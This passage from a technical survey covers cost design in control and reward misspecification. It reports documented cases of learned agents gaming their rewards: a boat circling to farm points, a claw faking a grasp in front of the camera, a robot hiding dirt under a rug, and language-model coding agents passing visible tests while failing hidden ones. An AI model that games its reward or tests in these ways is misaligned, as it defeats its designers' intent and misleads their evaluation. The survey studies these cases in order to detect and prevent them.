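|---|---|---|
| MPC | Best tracking; fails on the realistic model | Not tested |
| Reinforcement learning | Worse tracking; fails on the realistic model | Passes every gate on both models |

The network trained on gate progress flew closer to the centre of each gate. The researchers then examined the value each controller assigned to different positions in front of a gate. The value depended on the distance from the reference under the tracking cost, but fell near the gate's frame under gate progress. A quadratic tracking cost is the same for a 20-centimetre deviation towards the frame as for one towards the centre, although only the deviation towards the frame is dangerous.

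The comparison across objectives is good evidence that the tracking cost was a poor proxy for this race. It is weaker evidence about optimal control in general, because the table has no result for optimal control with gate progress. Song and colleagues write that classical methods can't optimise gate progress because it is not convex. Sampling-based MPC can handle non-convex objectives, but they did not try it. It might have failed anyway, because a controller with a short look-ahead could rush at one gate at an angle that makes it miss the next.

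The headline comparison also favoured the learner because its training for the real drone varied drag and thrust, while neither classical method planned for a range of models. A robust MPC might have narrowed the gap in success rates. This difference can't explain the result of the crossed experiment, which left that variation out.

### A pendulum task where the cost fits

An earlier paper, *Benchmarking model-free and model-based optimal control* (Koryakovskiy, Kudruss and colleagues, 2017), used a task that a quadratic cost describes well. The controller had to swing a simulated cart's hanging pendulum upright and return the cart to the centre of its track within five seconds. The learner and MPC received the same quadratic cost, and the MPC problem also included the learner's discount factor of 0.99.

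Flipping the sign of the cost did not make a usable reward. Learning was very slow until a penalty of 1,000 was added for leaving the track. Without discounting, the learner failed or its value estimates diverged. A potential-based bonus, meant to reduce the leftover error that squared penalties tend to produce, lowered the total cost only slightly, from 19.88 to 19.76. Training took 200,000 episodes, or more than eleven days of simulated time.

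When the model was exact, the trained controller moved the cart and pendulum nearly as an ideal MPC that ignored computing time did. An MPC fast enough for real use could look only three seconds ahead instead of five, and its commands were further from the optimum than the trained controller's.

The researchers then added friction to the pendulum's joint without including it in the model. They measured regret, the extra cost compared with the best controller for the changed system.

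| Comparison | Which had lower regret |
|---|---|
| Ideal MPC and the learned controller, neither adapting | MPC at low friction, the learned controller from a coefficient of about 0.09 |
| Ideal MPC without adaptation, and the learned controller after 5% more training on the changed system | The learned controller above about 0.04 |
| Ideal MPC that estimates the friction as it runs, and the learned controller after 5% more training | MPC throughout |
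| Real-time MPC that estimates the friction, and the learned controller after 5% more training | The learned controller up to about 0.07, then MPC |

Omitting friction from the model removed MPC's advantage over a learner that could retrain, even though friction with a coefficient of 0.04 changes the system's energy use by only 6.1%. But MPC performed best of all when its model included a friction parameter that it only had to estimate. Errors that no parameter in the model can represent hurt MPC most.

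Both studies suggest that learning is no better at minimising a given cost when a good model is available. The tasks differ in how much the cost leaves out. Standing upright at the centre of the track is almost the whole pendulum task, but following a timed path through the gates is only one, fragile way to race.

### A wrong cost that corrects a wrong model

The best cost inside an MPC doesn't always describe the task, because it may also have to compensate for errors in the model. Bahari Kordabad, Zanon and Gros prove in *Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control* that an MPC with a wrong model can still issue the optimal commands, given the right changes to its stage and terminal costs.

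Let $V^\star(x)$ be the lowest expected cost from state $x$ on the real system, and let $Q^\star(x,u)$ be the expected cost of issuing command $u$ first and acting optimally afterwards. Let $\hat f(x,u)$ be the next state according to the wrong model. The altered costs are

$$\hat\ell(x,u) = Q^\star(x,u) - V^\star\big(\hat f(x,u)\big), \qquad \hat\Phi(x) = V^\star(x).$$

For a plan of two steps through the predicted states $x_1$ and $x_2$, the total is

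$$
\begin{aligned}
\hat\ell(x_0,u_0) + \hat\ell(x_1,u_1) + \hat\Phi(x_2) &= Q^\star(x_0,u_0) - V^\star(x_1) + Q^\star(x_1,u_1) - V^\star(x_2) + V^\star(x_2) \\
&= Q^\star(x_0,u_0) + \big[\,Q^\star(x_1,u_1) - V^\star(x_1)\,\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The bracket is never negative, and it is zero if $u_1$ is optimal in $x_1$. The solver can therefore make it zero for any $x_1$ the model predicts, so the best first command is the one that minimises $Q^\star(x_0,u_0)$, which is the optimal command for the real system. Longer plans only add more brackets of the same kind.

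A system with one state shows what happens to the weights. Suppose the real system is $x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + u_k$, the stage cost is $0.28x^2 + u^2$, and there is no discounting. The optimal command is $-0.6x$, and the lowest total cost is $x^2$. Now suppose the engineer's model leaves out the growth and predicts $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k$. With the true stage cost and a long horizon, MPC issues about $-0.41x$. On the real system this costs $1.2x^2$, or 20% more than necessary. The altered stage cost is

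$$\hat\ell(x,u) = 0.28x^2 + u^2 + (1.2x+u)^2 - (x+u)^2 = 0.72x^2 + 0.4xu + u^2 .$$

With this stage cost and a terminal cost of $x^2$, MPC issues exactly $-0.6x$ at any horizon, although its model is still wrong. The designer's preferences haven't changed, but the weight on error has risen from 0.28 to 0.72, and the cost has a new term that combines error and effort.

Even with a perfect model, the cost may need to be altered. If the true objective discounts the future and the MPC does not, the stage cost has to account for the missing discount.

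Nobody knows $V^\star$ and $Q^\star$ beforehand, so Bahari Kordabad and colleagues give the MPC adjustable costs and tune them with reinforcement learning. For a simulated inverted pendulum with a linearised model, 500 learning steps brought the commands closer to the optimal ones. The commands did not match exactly because the tuned costs were quadratic, and quadratic costs cannot represent the ideal ones exactly. The theorem also assumes that $V^\star$ stays finite along the model's predictions. It further assumes that the model and the real system have the same state, which Gros calls a strong assumption.

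The alteration corrects errors in the model but not in the objective. $V^\star$ comes from the original stage cost, so if that cost misstates the task, the tuned MPC will still optimize the wrong objective. Somebody still has to supply the objective, either as a written cost or as people's preferences between runs.

### When tuning the cost helps

Engineers normally fit the model to data, then put what they want to minimise in the cost and the limits they must respect in the constraints. But the model that best fits the data does not necessarily give the best controller. Gros proposes treating the model, cost and constraints as adjustable parts of one controller and judging them only by how well the real system performs.

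How much this helps varies widely. Gros expects little improvement in a smooth tracking problem where the system stays near a fixed target and away from its limits, which is where the traditional tracking cost works well. More improvement is likely when the best operating point lies on a limit, prices or references keep changing, or the task is a race or must finish in minimum time. The drone results fit this pattern. In a simulated home-energy system, reinforcement learning significantly improved an MPC whose model the designers had already fitted to data.

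Tuning an MPC in this way usually means solving its optimisation problem repeatedly during training, which is slow for a robot with many joints. Cai and colleagues avoid this with a method called cost matching. They record a simulated humanoid walking under MPC and add up the discounted cost it incurred from each moment onwards. They then feed the recorded commands through the MPC's model, add up the cost it predicts, and adjust the model and the weights to bring the two totals closer together, which doesn't require a solver.

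Training raised the terminal weights considerably, which makes sense for a controller that looks only a short way ahead. It also raised the torque penalties and slightly lowered the weight on following the planned foot motion, which the designers had apparently set too high for the robot's balance.

The gains over the hand-tuned weights were modest. In six simulated trials with pushes, the average tracking error fell by 1.3%, peak effort by 5.3% and the largest deviation after a push by 4.8%. Settling time fell by 31%, but only from 0.053 to 0.037 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each case. The error in linear momentum rose by 1%. The size of such gains depends on how well somebody tuned the weights by hand. The method also minimises the gap between predicted and measured cost, not the cost itself, so a closer match doesn't guarantee a better controller.

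### Adding a learned correction to MPC

Jeon and colleagues leave the MPC's cost function unchanged and add a second controller, a small network. A hundred times a second, MPC computes torques for the humanoid's joints, and the network adds a correction to the leg torques. The network has little effect at the start of training, so the robot already walks roughly as it would under MPC alone, and the network doesn't have to discover walking by chance.

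The network's reward can include events that the MPC problem leaves out. For example, keeping the legs from hitting each other would require extra MPC constraints at every step of the plan, which would slow the solver down. The reward only needs a penalty of 1 for each collision. In a simulated fast turn at a commanded speed of 2.25 m/s, MPC alone ended in a self-collision, while the combined controller kept the robot walking. The combined controller also handled uneven ground and gaits that were absent from training, and it learned faster than a network trained without MPC.

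The reward has ten terms but none for foot placement, time in the air or step rhythm, which designers often add for walking robots. The MPC's reference already supplies that information. The network's torques generally opposed the MPC's commands rather than just refining them, especially just before a foot touched the ground, when the planned contact times are most likely to be wrong.

This arrangement weakens some of the original reasons for using a cost function. The designer has to choose weights for both the MPC and the reward, and the added torques change the plan after the solver has checked it against its limits.

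## How does a mis-specified reward produce unintended behaviour?

A mis-specified reward ranks behaviours differently from the true objective. Unintended behaviour can also arise because the learner failed to find the highest-scoring behaviour, or because it learned a goal that matched the reward only in training. All three faults can look the same in the controller's behaviour, but each needs a different fix.

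### One behaviour, three causes

In *Q-Learning Lab*, Jueng (2026) gives an example small enough to solve exactly. A learner starts in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid and has to reach a goal in the opposite corner, eight moves away. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, every other move gives −0.1, and γ is 0.95. Falling into either of two pits, each four moves from the start, ends the episode and normally gives −10. Jueng changed this reward to 5 and then to 20. Both times, the learner went to a pit in all ten training runs.

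Only the reward of 20 makes a pit the best destination. If the pit's reward is $R$, the returns from the start are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{goal:}\quad & -0.1\sum_{k=0}^{6} 0.95^k + 0.95^7 \times 10 \approx 6.38,\\
\text{pit:}\quad & -0.1\sum_{k=0}^{2} 0.95^k + 0.95^3 R \approx 0.857R - 0.285 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The two are equal at $R \approx 7.774$.

| Pit reward | Return at the goal | Return at a pit | Best policy | Learned policy |
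|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.38 | 4.00 | Goal | Pit |
| 20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | Pit | Pit |

Jueng checked this with value iteration, which applies the Bellman operator to a table of values until they stop changing. Value iteration uses the dynamics and reward directly instead of exploring, so it finds the best policy even where a learner would miss it. With a pit reward of 5, that policy goes to the goal. The learner went to the pit because the pit is closer and ends the episode, so it rarely reached the goal. Better exploration would fix this. With a pit reward of 20, better exploration would only lead the learner to the pit sooner, so the designer has to change the reward. Jueng reports first mistaking the case with a reward of 5 for reward hacking.

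The third cause is goal misgeneralisation, as in the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin after it was moved. Value iteration on the training levels would not have revealed this problem, because running to the end of the level was optimal there.

A designer can check a written reward by using it to score a good run of the intended behaviour and comparing the result with the score for what the robot actually does. If the intended behaviour scores lower, the reward is wrong, and if it scores higher, the learner has failed to find behaviour that the reward already favours. This check works even for a robot with dozens of joints, where nobody could fill in a table of values.

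### The boat, the shields and the claw

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, many of them first-hand. Three of the 26 show how a reward can go wrong.

In 2016, researchers trained a controller to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and used the game's score as the reward. They assumed that a high score would mean a good race, but players also score by hitting targets along the course. The controller found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the controller scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than was possible by driving the course normally.

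The course has a limited number of targets to pass, while the lagoon gives points for as long as the episode lasts. The fault therefore depends on the layout as well as the score, and the same reward might have produced a boat that raced if the track had no lagoon. Like the bicycle that rode in circles, the boat gained reward on every loop, whereas a potential-based bonus would have added up to zero over each one.

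The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of simulated battles in which a separate learned controller commands each unit. The designers rewarded the controllers for every hit point or shield point the enemy lost. But some enemy units regrow their shields. Suppose such a unit has 50 shield points and 50 hit points. Destroying it before its shield regrows earns a reward of 100. Wearing down its shield and letting it regrow earns 50 each time, without limit. The controllers learned to do this even when they could have destroyed the enemy. After the designers closed this loophole, the controllers found a way to break the simulator.

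The third controller had to grasp objects with a simulated claw. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to success, and a program inferred the reward from their choices. They saw the scene from only one camera, so the reward measured how the scene looked from that position. The controller learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

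### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts such errors into three types. Each can occur with the cart if its designer wants it to reach the mark quickly without wearing out the motor.

A reward can be mis-specified by giving the right terms the wrong weights. If the penalty on effort is far too small, the cart accelerates and brakes at full power on every trip.

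A reward based on the wrong concept measures something other than what the designer cares about. If the reward measures average speed instead of arrival time, the cart can score well by racing back and forth along the track.

A reward with the wrong scope measures the right thing in too few places or at too few times. Suppose the program penalises distance from the mark only while a camera can see the cart, and the camera covers only the last metre before the mark. A cart that stays out of view never incurs the penalty.

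The boat's score and the StarCraft damage count are examples of wrong concepts. The claw's reward could be a wrong concept, because it measured appearance, or a wrong scope, because it covered only one viewpoint. The types overlap in other cases too. Pan and colleagues class a reward that omits political cost as a wrong concept, but omitting political cost is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero.

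### Nine proxies in four simulators

To study when such errors do harm, Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulators, trained controllers on each reward, and scored them on a separate true reward. In the traffic simulator, the controller drives a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the pandemic simulator, it tightens or loosens social-distancing rules each day. The other two are the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river, and a simulated diabetes patient who needs insulin.

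They varied the size of the networks, changing the number of parameters by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

| Simulator | Proxy reward | Type of error | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on acceleration | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
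| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | Weights | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Concept | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Concept | Yes, without a jump |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell sharply once the network passed a certain size.

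One of the sudden drops happened where cars join a highway from a ramp. Smaller networks let the controlled car merge, which slowed the others slightly, while larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 20 m/s and would slow to 18 m/s to let one car in. The average speed of all 21 cars is 18 m/s if it merges, but $20 \times 20 / 21$, or about 19 m/s, if it stops. Stopping therefore earns a higher proxy reward, even though the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

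In the pandemic simulator, the larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the proxy reward was high. But people faced strict rules when they could see few signs of infection, a political cost that lowered the true reward.

The insulin case is more debatable. The proxy measured the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, at \$1,350 for an emergency visit and \$0.32 for a unit of insulin. Larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues present this choice of true reward as the view of a patient with little money. A doctor might call health the true objective and cost the proxy, and the larger networks would then look better than the smaller ones.

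Riverraid shows that a faulty proxy can be harmless. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points at checkpoints, so both rewards rose. (Some controllers did find a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level, where nothing can hit it.)

Pan and colleagues also tested measures of capability other than network size. In the traffic task, finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More virus testing, which gave the pandemic controller better information, lowered the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, when the reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

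A sudden drop is hard to predict from smaller networks. Detectors that compare a controller's choices with those of a trusted one were also tested, and every detector reported did little better than chance on at least one task.

### Do more capable systems exploit rewards more?

Later studies confirm that optimising a faulty proxy often does harm, but their results differ on whether greater capability makes the harm worse. Most of them use language models instead of physical controllers.

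In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks with two sets of tests. The agents could see tests of single features, while hidden tests combined those features. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. Scores dropped less on the hidden tests for stronger models than for weaker ones, but no model eliminated the drop. Zhao and colleagues call this drop reward hacking, but it also includes failures of ability, since a weak model may write features that work separately and be unable to make them work together. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the trend that Pan and colleagues found.

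*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less hacking in larger models, though its largest model still had a hacking rate of 11.9% under an improved reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models of three sizes learned to exploit a weak grader at comparable rates, although the larger ones also did better by a stricter standard. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that hacking appeared only above a certain model size, which fits the sudden drops in the earlier study.

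These results can be reconciled if greater capability improves both the intended behaviour and the exploit. On the highway, even small networks could merge, but only large ones learned to exploit the reward by stopping. In programming, making the features work together is difficult, so a stronger model gains more from doing the task properly. Whether capability helps or hurts may depend on whether the intended behaviour or the exploit is harder to learn.

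### Why safe proxies are rare

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is certain to be safe. They call two reward functions hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, switching from one policy to the other raises one return and lowers the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and an improvement on the proxy can never make the true return worse.

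One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic then scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. The rewards are hackable because a higher proxy score can mean less value for the owner. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are unhackable, because any increase in the proxy score is at least 1 and leaving out the kitchen loses the owner at most 1.

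The proxy is no longer safe if the robot may act at random. Compare a robot that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.9, and one that always cleans only the kitchen. The first has the higher proxy return (0.9 against 0) but the lower true return (0.9 against 1). Randomness allows small differences in the proxy return, which the value of the room missing from the proxy can outweigh.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this to any environment with finitely many states and commands. If the set of policies includes every slight variation of some randomised policy, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all the policies in the set exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

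The reason is that return is linear in how often a policy does each thing. Let $F^\pi(x,u)$ be the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ issues command $u$ in state $x$. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{x,u} r(x,u)\, F^\pi(x,u).$$

With these visit counts as coordinates, each policy is a point and each reward is a direction in which the return rises. If two rewards have different directions, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. When every slight variation of a policy is available, that step leads to another policy in the set, and the two policies form a hackable pair. Such pairs are absent only if the two rewards have the same direction, within the ways the policies can vary, or if one reward gives every policy the same return.

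Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't make the proxy safe, because that set also contains slight variations. Safe proxies do exist for a finite list of policies, such as the robot's deterministic choices. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of that result, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on one straight line.

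The same paper proves a similar theorem for controllers that plan with a model, as MPC does. On the same kind of policy set, any two models that rank policies differently reverse the order of some pair, even if the reward is exactly right. The paper also bounds the size of these reversals. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most 0.001, no pair can be reversed by more than 1 under both models when $1/(1-\gamma)$ is below about 32 steps.

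The theorem about rewards shows that some pair of policies is ranked in opposite orders by the proxy and the true reward, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts tiny reversals and cases where a policy with a low proxy return has a high true return but no learner would ever discover it.

### A proxy that works until it is optimised hard

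A less strict definition covers any case where optimising the proxy leaves the designer worse off than before. For example, a warehouse manager may want a cart to deliver loads of glass unbroken, while the cart's reward measures only speed.

| Speed in m/s (proxy) | Trips per hour | Share unbroken | Unbroken loads per hour (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 95% | 19 |
| 3 | 30 | 90% | 27 |
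| 4 | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| 5 | 50 | 10% | 5 |

Human drivers use the three lowest speeds equally often and deliver an average of 18.7 unbroken loads per hour. In their records, the correlation between speed and unbroken loads is above 0.99, so speed looks like an excellent proxy for unbroken loads. A learner that raises the speed to 3 m/s also delivers more unbroken loads. Above 3 m/s, unbroken deliveries fall as speed increases, and at 5 m/s the cart delivers about a quarter as many unbroken loads per hour as the drivers did.

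*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that this rise and fall is common when a learner optimises a proxy. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Stopping the optimisation early avoids the fall but may also forgo some true reward. For example, a cautious manager who stopped at 2 m/s would lose 8 unbroken loads per hour.

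*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds its definition of reward hacking on this pattern. The definition starts from a base policy, such as the human drivers. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and commands that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

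The two definitions disagree about 4 m/s. According to Skalse and colleagues, speed is already a hackable proxy there, because going from 3 to 4 m/s raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, a cart is hacking at 5 m/s but not at 4 m/s, where it still delivers more than the drivers.

The later definition also comes with a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation, $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ the gains over the base policy in average reward per step, and $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

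$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The number $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visits differ from those of the base policy. A cart that always drives at 3 m/s uses that speed three times as often as the drivers do, so $\chi^2 = 3 - 1 = 2$. The formula then guarantees a gain of at least 8.2 unbroken loads per hour, and the actual gain is 8.3. At 4 or 5 m/s, which the drivers never use, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee.

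This suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty for leaving the states and commands the base policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues tried it in three of the simulators Pan and colleagues had used. For the insulin task they swapped the two rewards, so that health was the true objective and the proxy emphasised cost. The table gives the true returns, where higher is better.

| Simulator | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the proxy with the penalty | Trained on the true reward |
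|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |

Training on the proxy alone did much worse than the base policy in all three. The penalty reversed this, although in the pandemic simulator it recovered only a small part of what training on the true reward achieved. These results are medians of five runs at the best penalty weight, which a designer who can't measure the true reward would have trouble finding.

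The correlation between a proxy reward and the true objective depends on whose behaviour the designer samples. Laidlaw and colleagues found that higher average speed on the highway goes with shorter commutes when the controlled cars imitate human drivers. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation for the same proxy across whole runs of their learned controllers and found that it was negative. In most of their other tests the correlation was positive, even where the controller exploited the proxy. A high correlation in old data is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimise.

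### A robot that hides the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) presents a case in which the gap between proxy and true reward can be counted exactly. A robot moves on a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The true reward counts units delivered to the bin. The proxy comes from a cheap sensor that counts cells without visible dirt, up to 24.

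After 500 episodes of training on the proxy, a learner had covered dirt twice, delivered none, and ended with a sensor reading of 23. A hand-written policy that delivered the dirt scored almost the same on the sensor as one that hid it all, averaging 23.9 against 24.0 over 20 layouts, but hiding dirt takes one action and delivering it takes many.

The remedy adds a cost of 1 each time the robot covers dirt, and another 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Every unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered, covered or left in the robot, so over any episode

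$$\text{gain in the proxy} = \text{units delivered} + \text{cost}.$$

The cost therefore equals the gap between the proxy and the true reward. If a program ended the episode or blocked further actions once the cost reached a limit $K$, the robot would always deliver at least the proxy gain minus $K$. Osei proves this but hasn't tested such a limit, since the experiment used a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost instead.

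With the penalty, the robot stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four units. The sensor reading was again 23, up 3 from 20, so the cost was 1. Since the robot covered nothing, that cost must come from a unit it picked up and never delivered. The fourth unit stayed on the floor.

The penalty works here because the designer already knew both exploits and could detect them. Leaving aside discounting and a potential-based shaping bonus, the training reward adds up to

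$$\text{proxy gain} - 2 \times \text{cost} = \text{units delivered} - \text{cost},$$

which is the true reward with an extra penalty for cheating. The learner never received the true reward directly, but its designer had in effect written it down. An exploit that nobody had thought of would not appear in the cost.

The robot also needed help with exploration, so half of every training batch came from recorded demonstrations of genuine cleaning. In an earlier version, newer experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the robot trained on the proxy alone. So correcting the reward was not enough, much as in the grid with a pit reward of 5. The corrected version also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and both versions used a single layout, so the experiment doesn't show how much the penalty contributed by itself.

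### Language models

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, with rewards calculated by checking the text or code a model produces. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained copies of the same models on either a correct or a faulty reward. One task asked for an answer within a word limit, and the faulty reward favoured answers that exceeded it. Another asked for a fair comparison of two equally good responses, and the faulty reward favoured whichever came from a particular company's model. In the third, a programming task, the faulty reward favoured code that passed some of the tests but not all. Across three models, the faulty behaviour appeared in 0 to 15% of cases after training on the correct reward and in 59 to 100% after training on the faulty one. Both copies of each model had the same instructions,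 so the difference comes from the reward. The faulty rewards directly contradicted those instructions, so the high rates show how strongly training can override an instruction, but they don't show how often developers make such errors by accident.

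## How can a designer find faults in a reward before relying on it?

A designer can find many faults in a reward by hand, before training anything on it. Often the designer only needs to write down a few possible runs, work out the return of each, and check whether the better runs score higher. Knox and colleagues included this in a list of eight sanity checks, which they applied to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They examined ten of the papers closely and wrote to the authors for missing details.

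| Check | Sign of a fault | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of driving instead of its outcome, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19, and 2 more arguably |
| Preference order | A run that people agree is worse has a higher return | 7 of the 9 they could calculate |
| Risk tolerance | A policy riskier than people would accept scores better than not driving | All 9 |
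| Learnable loophole | Trained controllers have a bad habit that earns reward | One mild case |
| Missing attribute | No term measures an outcome that matters | All 10 |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusted the reward until one learner behaved well | All 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the termination rules or the time step | 9 of 10 |

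A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a problem, while failing the others is a warning. The count of missing attributes comes from the journal version of the review, where Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) treat it as a full check too. They compared each reward with a list of eight things that matter in driving, such as fuel, obeying the law and passenger experience, and call the exercise highly subjective.

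### Rewards for a way of driving

The shaping check follows a rule from the standard textbooks to reward outcomes and let the learner find out how to achieve them. The reward functions in the 13 papers instead rewarded cars for overtaking, or penalised them for changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead or, in one case, having the turn signal on. These rewards and penalties encourage habits that often go with good driving, but each habit is wrong in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

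A fuel penalty can also discourage a useful manoeuvre, such as accelerating out of the way of another car. But saving fuel, unlike steering straight, has value of its own because fuel costs money. If the weight is right, using less fuel can make the trip better overall even when it makes something else worse.

To pass the check, the designer writes the true reward and the shaping separately, then shows that the shaping is safe, either with a known guarantee, such as the one for potential-based bonuses, or with a persuasive argument. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely used shaping, and none separated it from the true reward. One of the eight reported that its racing car failed to take the best line because the shaped reward kept it in the centre of the track.

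Whether a reward term counts as shaping is sometimes a matter of judgement. One reward encouraged the car to keep to the right-hand lane, which is a legal requirement in some US states and shaping in others.

### A crash halfway or a parked car

A designer can check a reward's preference order with only two runs that everybody would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. The table gives the undiscounted returns for five of the nine rewards.

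| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the crash in the crowd, the review prints −515.71, but the reward's formula gives −2,342, which also fits the review's later results.)

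The first three rewards fail because the car earns more before it crashes than it loses in the crash. In CARLA it earns 1 for every metre of progress, so half of a 1-kilometre trip is worth 500, and gaining speed adds 3. Leaving the lane in the crash subtracts 2. Total damage to the car subtracts 0.00002, which is the reward for advancing a fiftieth of a millimetre.

These figures depend on assumptions about speed and trip length, but Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable choices to give the same ranking. Discounting would not fix the rewards that fail, because the crash comes last and its penalty would shrink the most. One of the seven failures is less serious because that reward was for a racing video game.

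The same method can reveal subtler faults. Suppose a taxi earns reward in proportion to the share of the route it covers. On average, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the one that cancels.

### How many kilometres per crash?

A reward can rank arriving above parking and parking above crashing, and still tolerate far too many crashes. To measure this, the designer finds the probability $p$ of arriving at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

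$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} .$$

Say arriving earns 10, crashing halfway earns −10 and staying parked earns 0. Then $0 = 10p - 10(1-p)$, so $p = 0.5$. At that probability there is one successful trip for every crash. The car also covers half a trip before crashing, so the distance per crash is

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) \times \text{trip length} = 1.5 \times 10\ \text{km} = 15\ \text{km}$$

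if trips are 10 kilometres long. Under this reward, a car that crashes every 16 kilometres is better than one that stays parked.

The designer can also calculate the penalty from an acceptable crash rate. One crash per million kilometres means almost 100,000 successful trips for each crash. The rewards for those trips total about 1,000,000, so the penalty for a crash has to be about 1,000,000 instead of 10.

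Expressing the reward in money makes a penalty that large easier to judge. If a trip is worth \$10, the penalty is \$1 million per crash. For comparison, Knox and colleagues cite the US Department of Transportation's 2020 figure of \$11.6 million for the value of a statistical life, which the government uses to price small reductions in the risk of death.

Two of the nine driving rewards passed the preference check. The intersection reward breaks even at 0.11 kilometres per crash and the crowd reward at 1.02. Knox and colleagues compared these figures with a rough estimate for drunk 16–17-year-old drivers in the US, which they made by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. Even the stricter reward would favour a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as those drivers.

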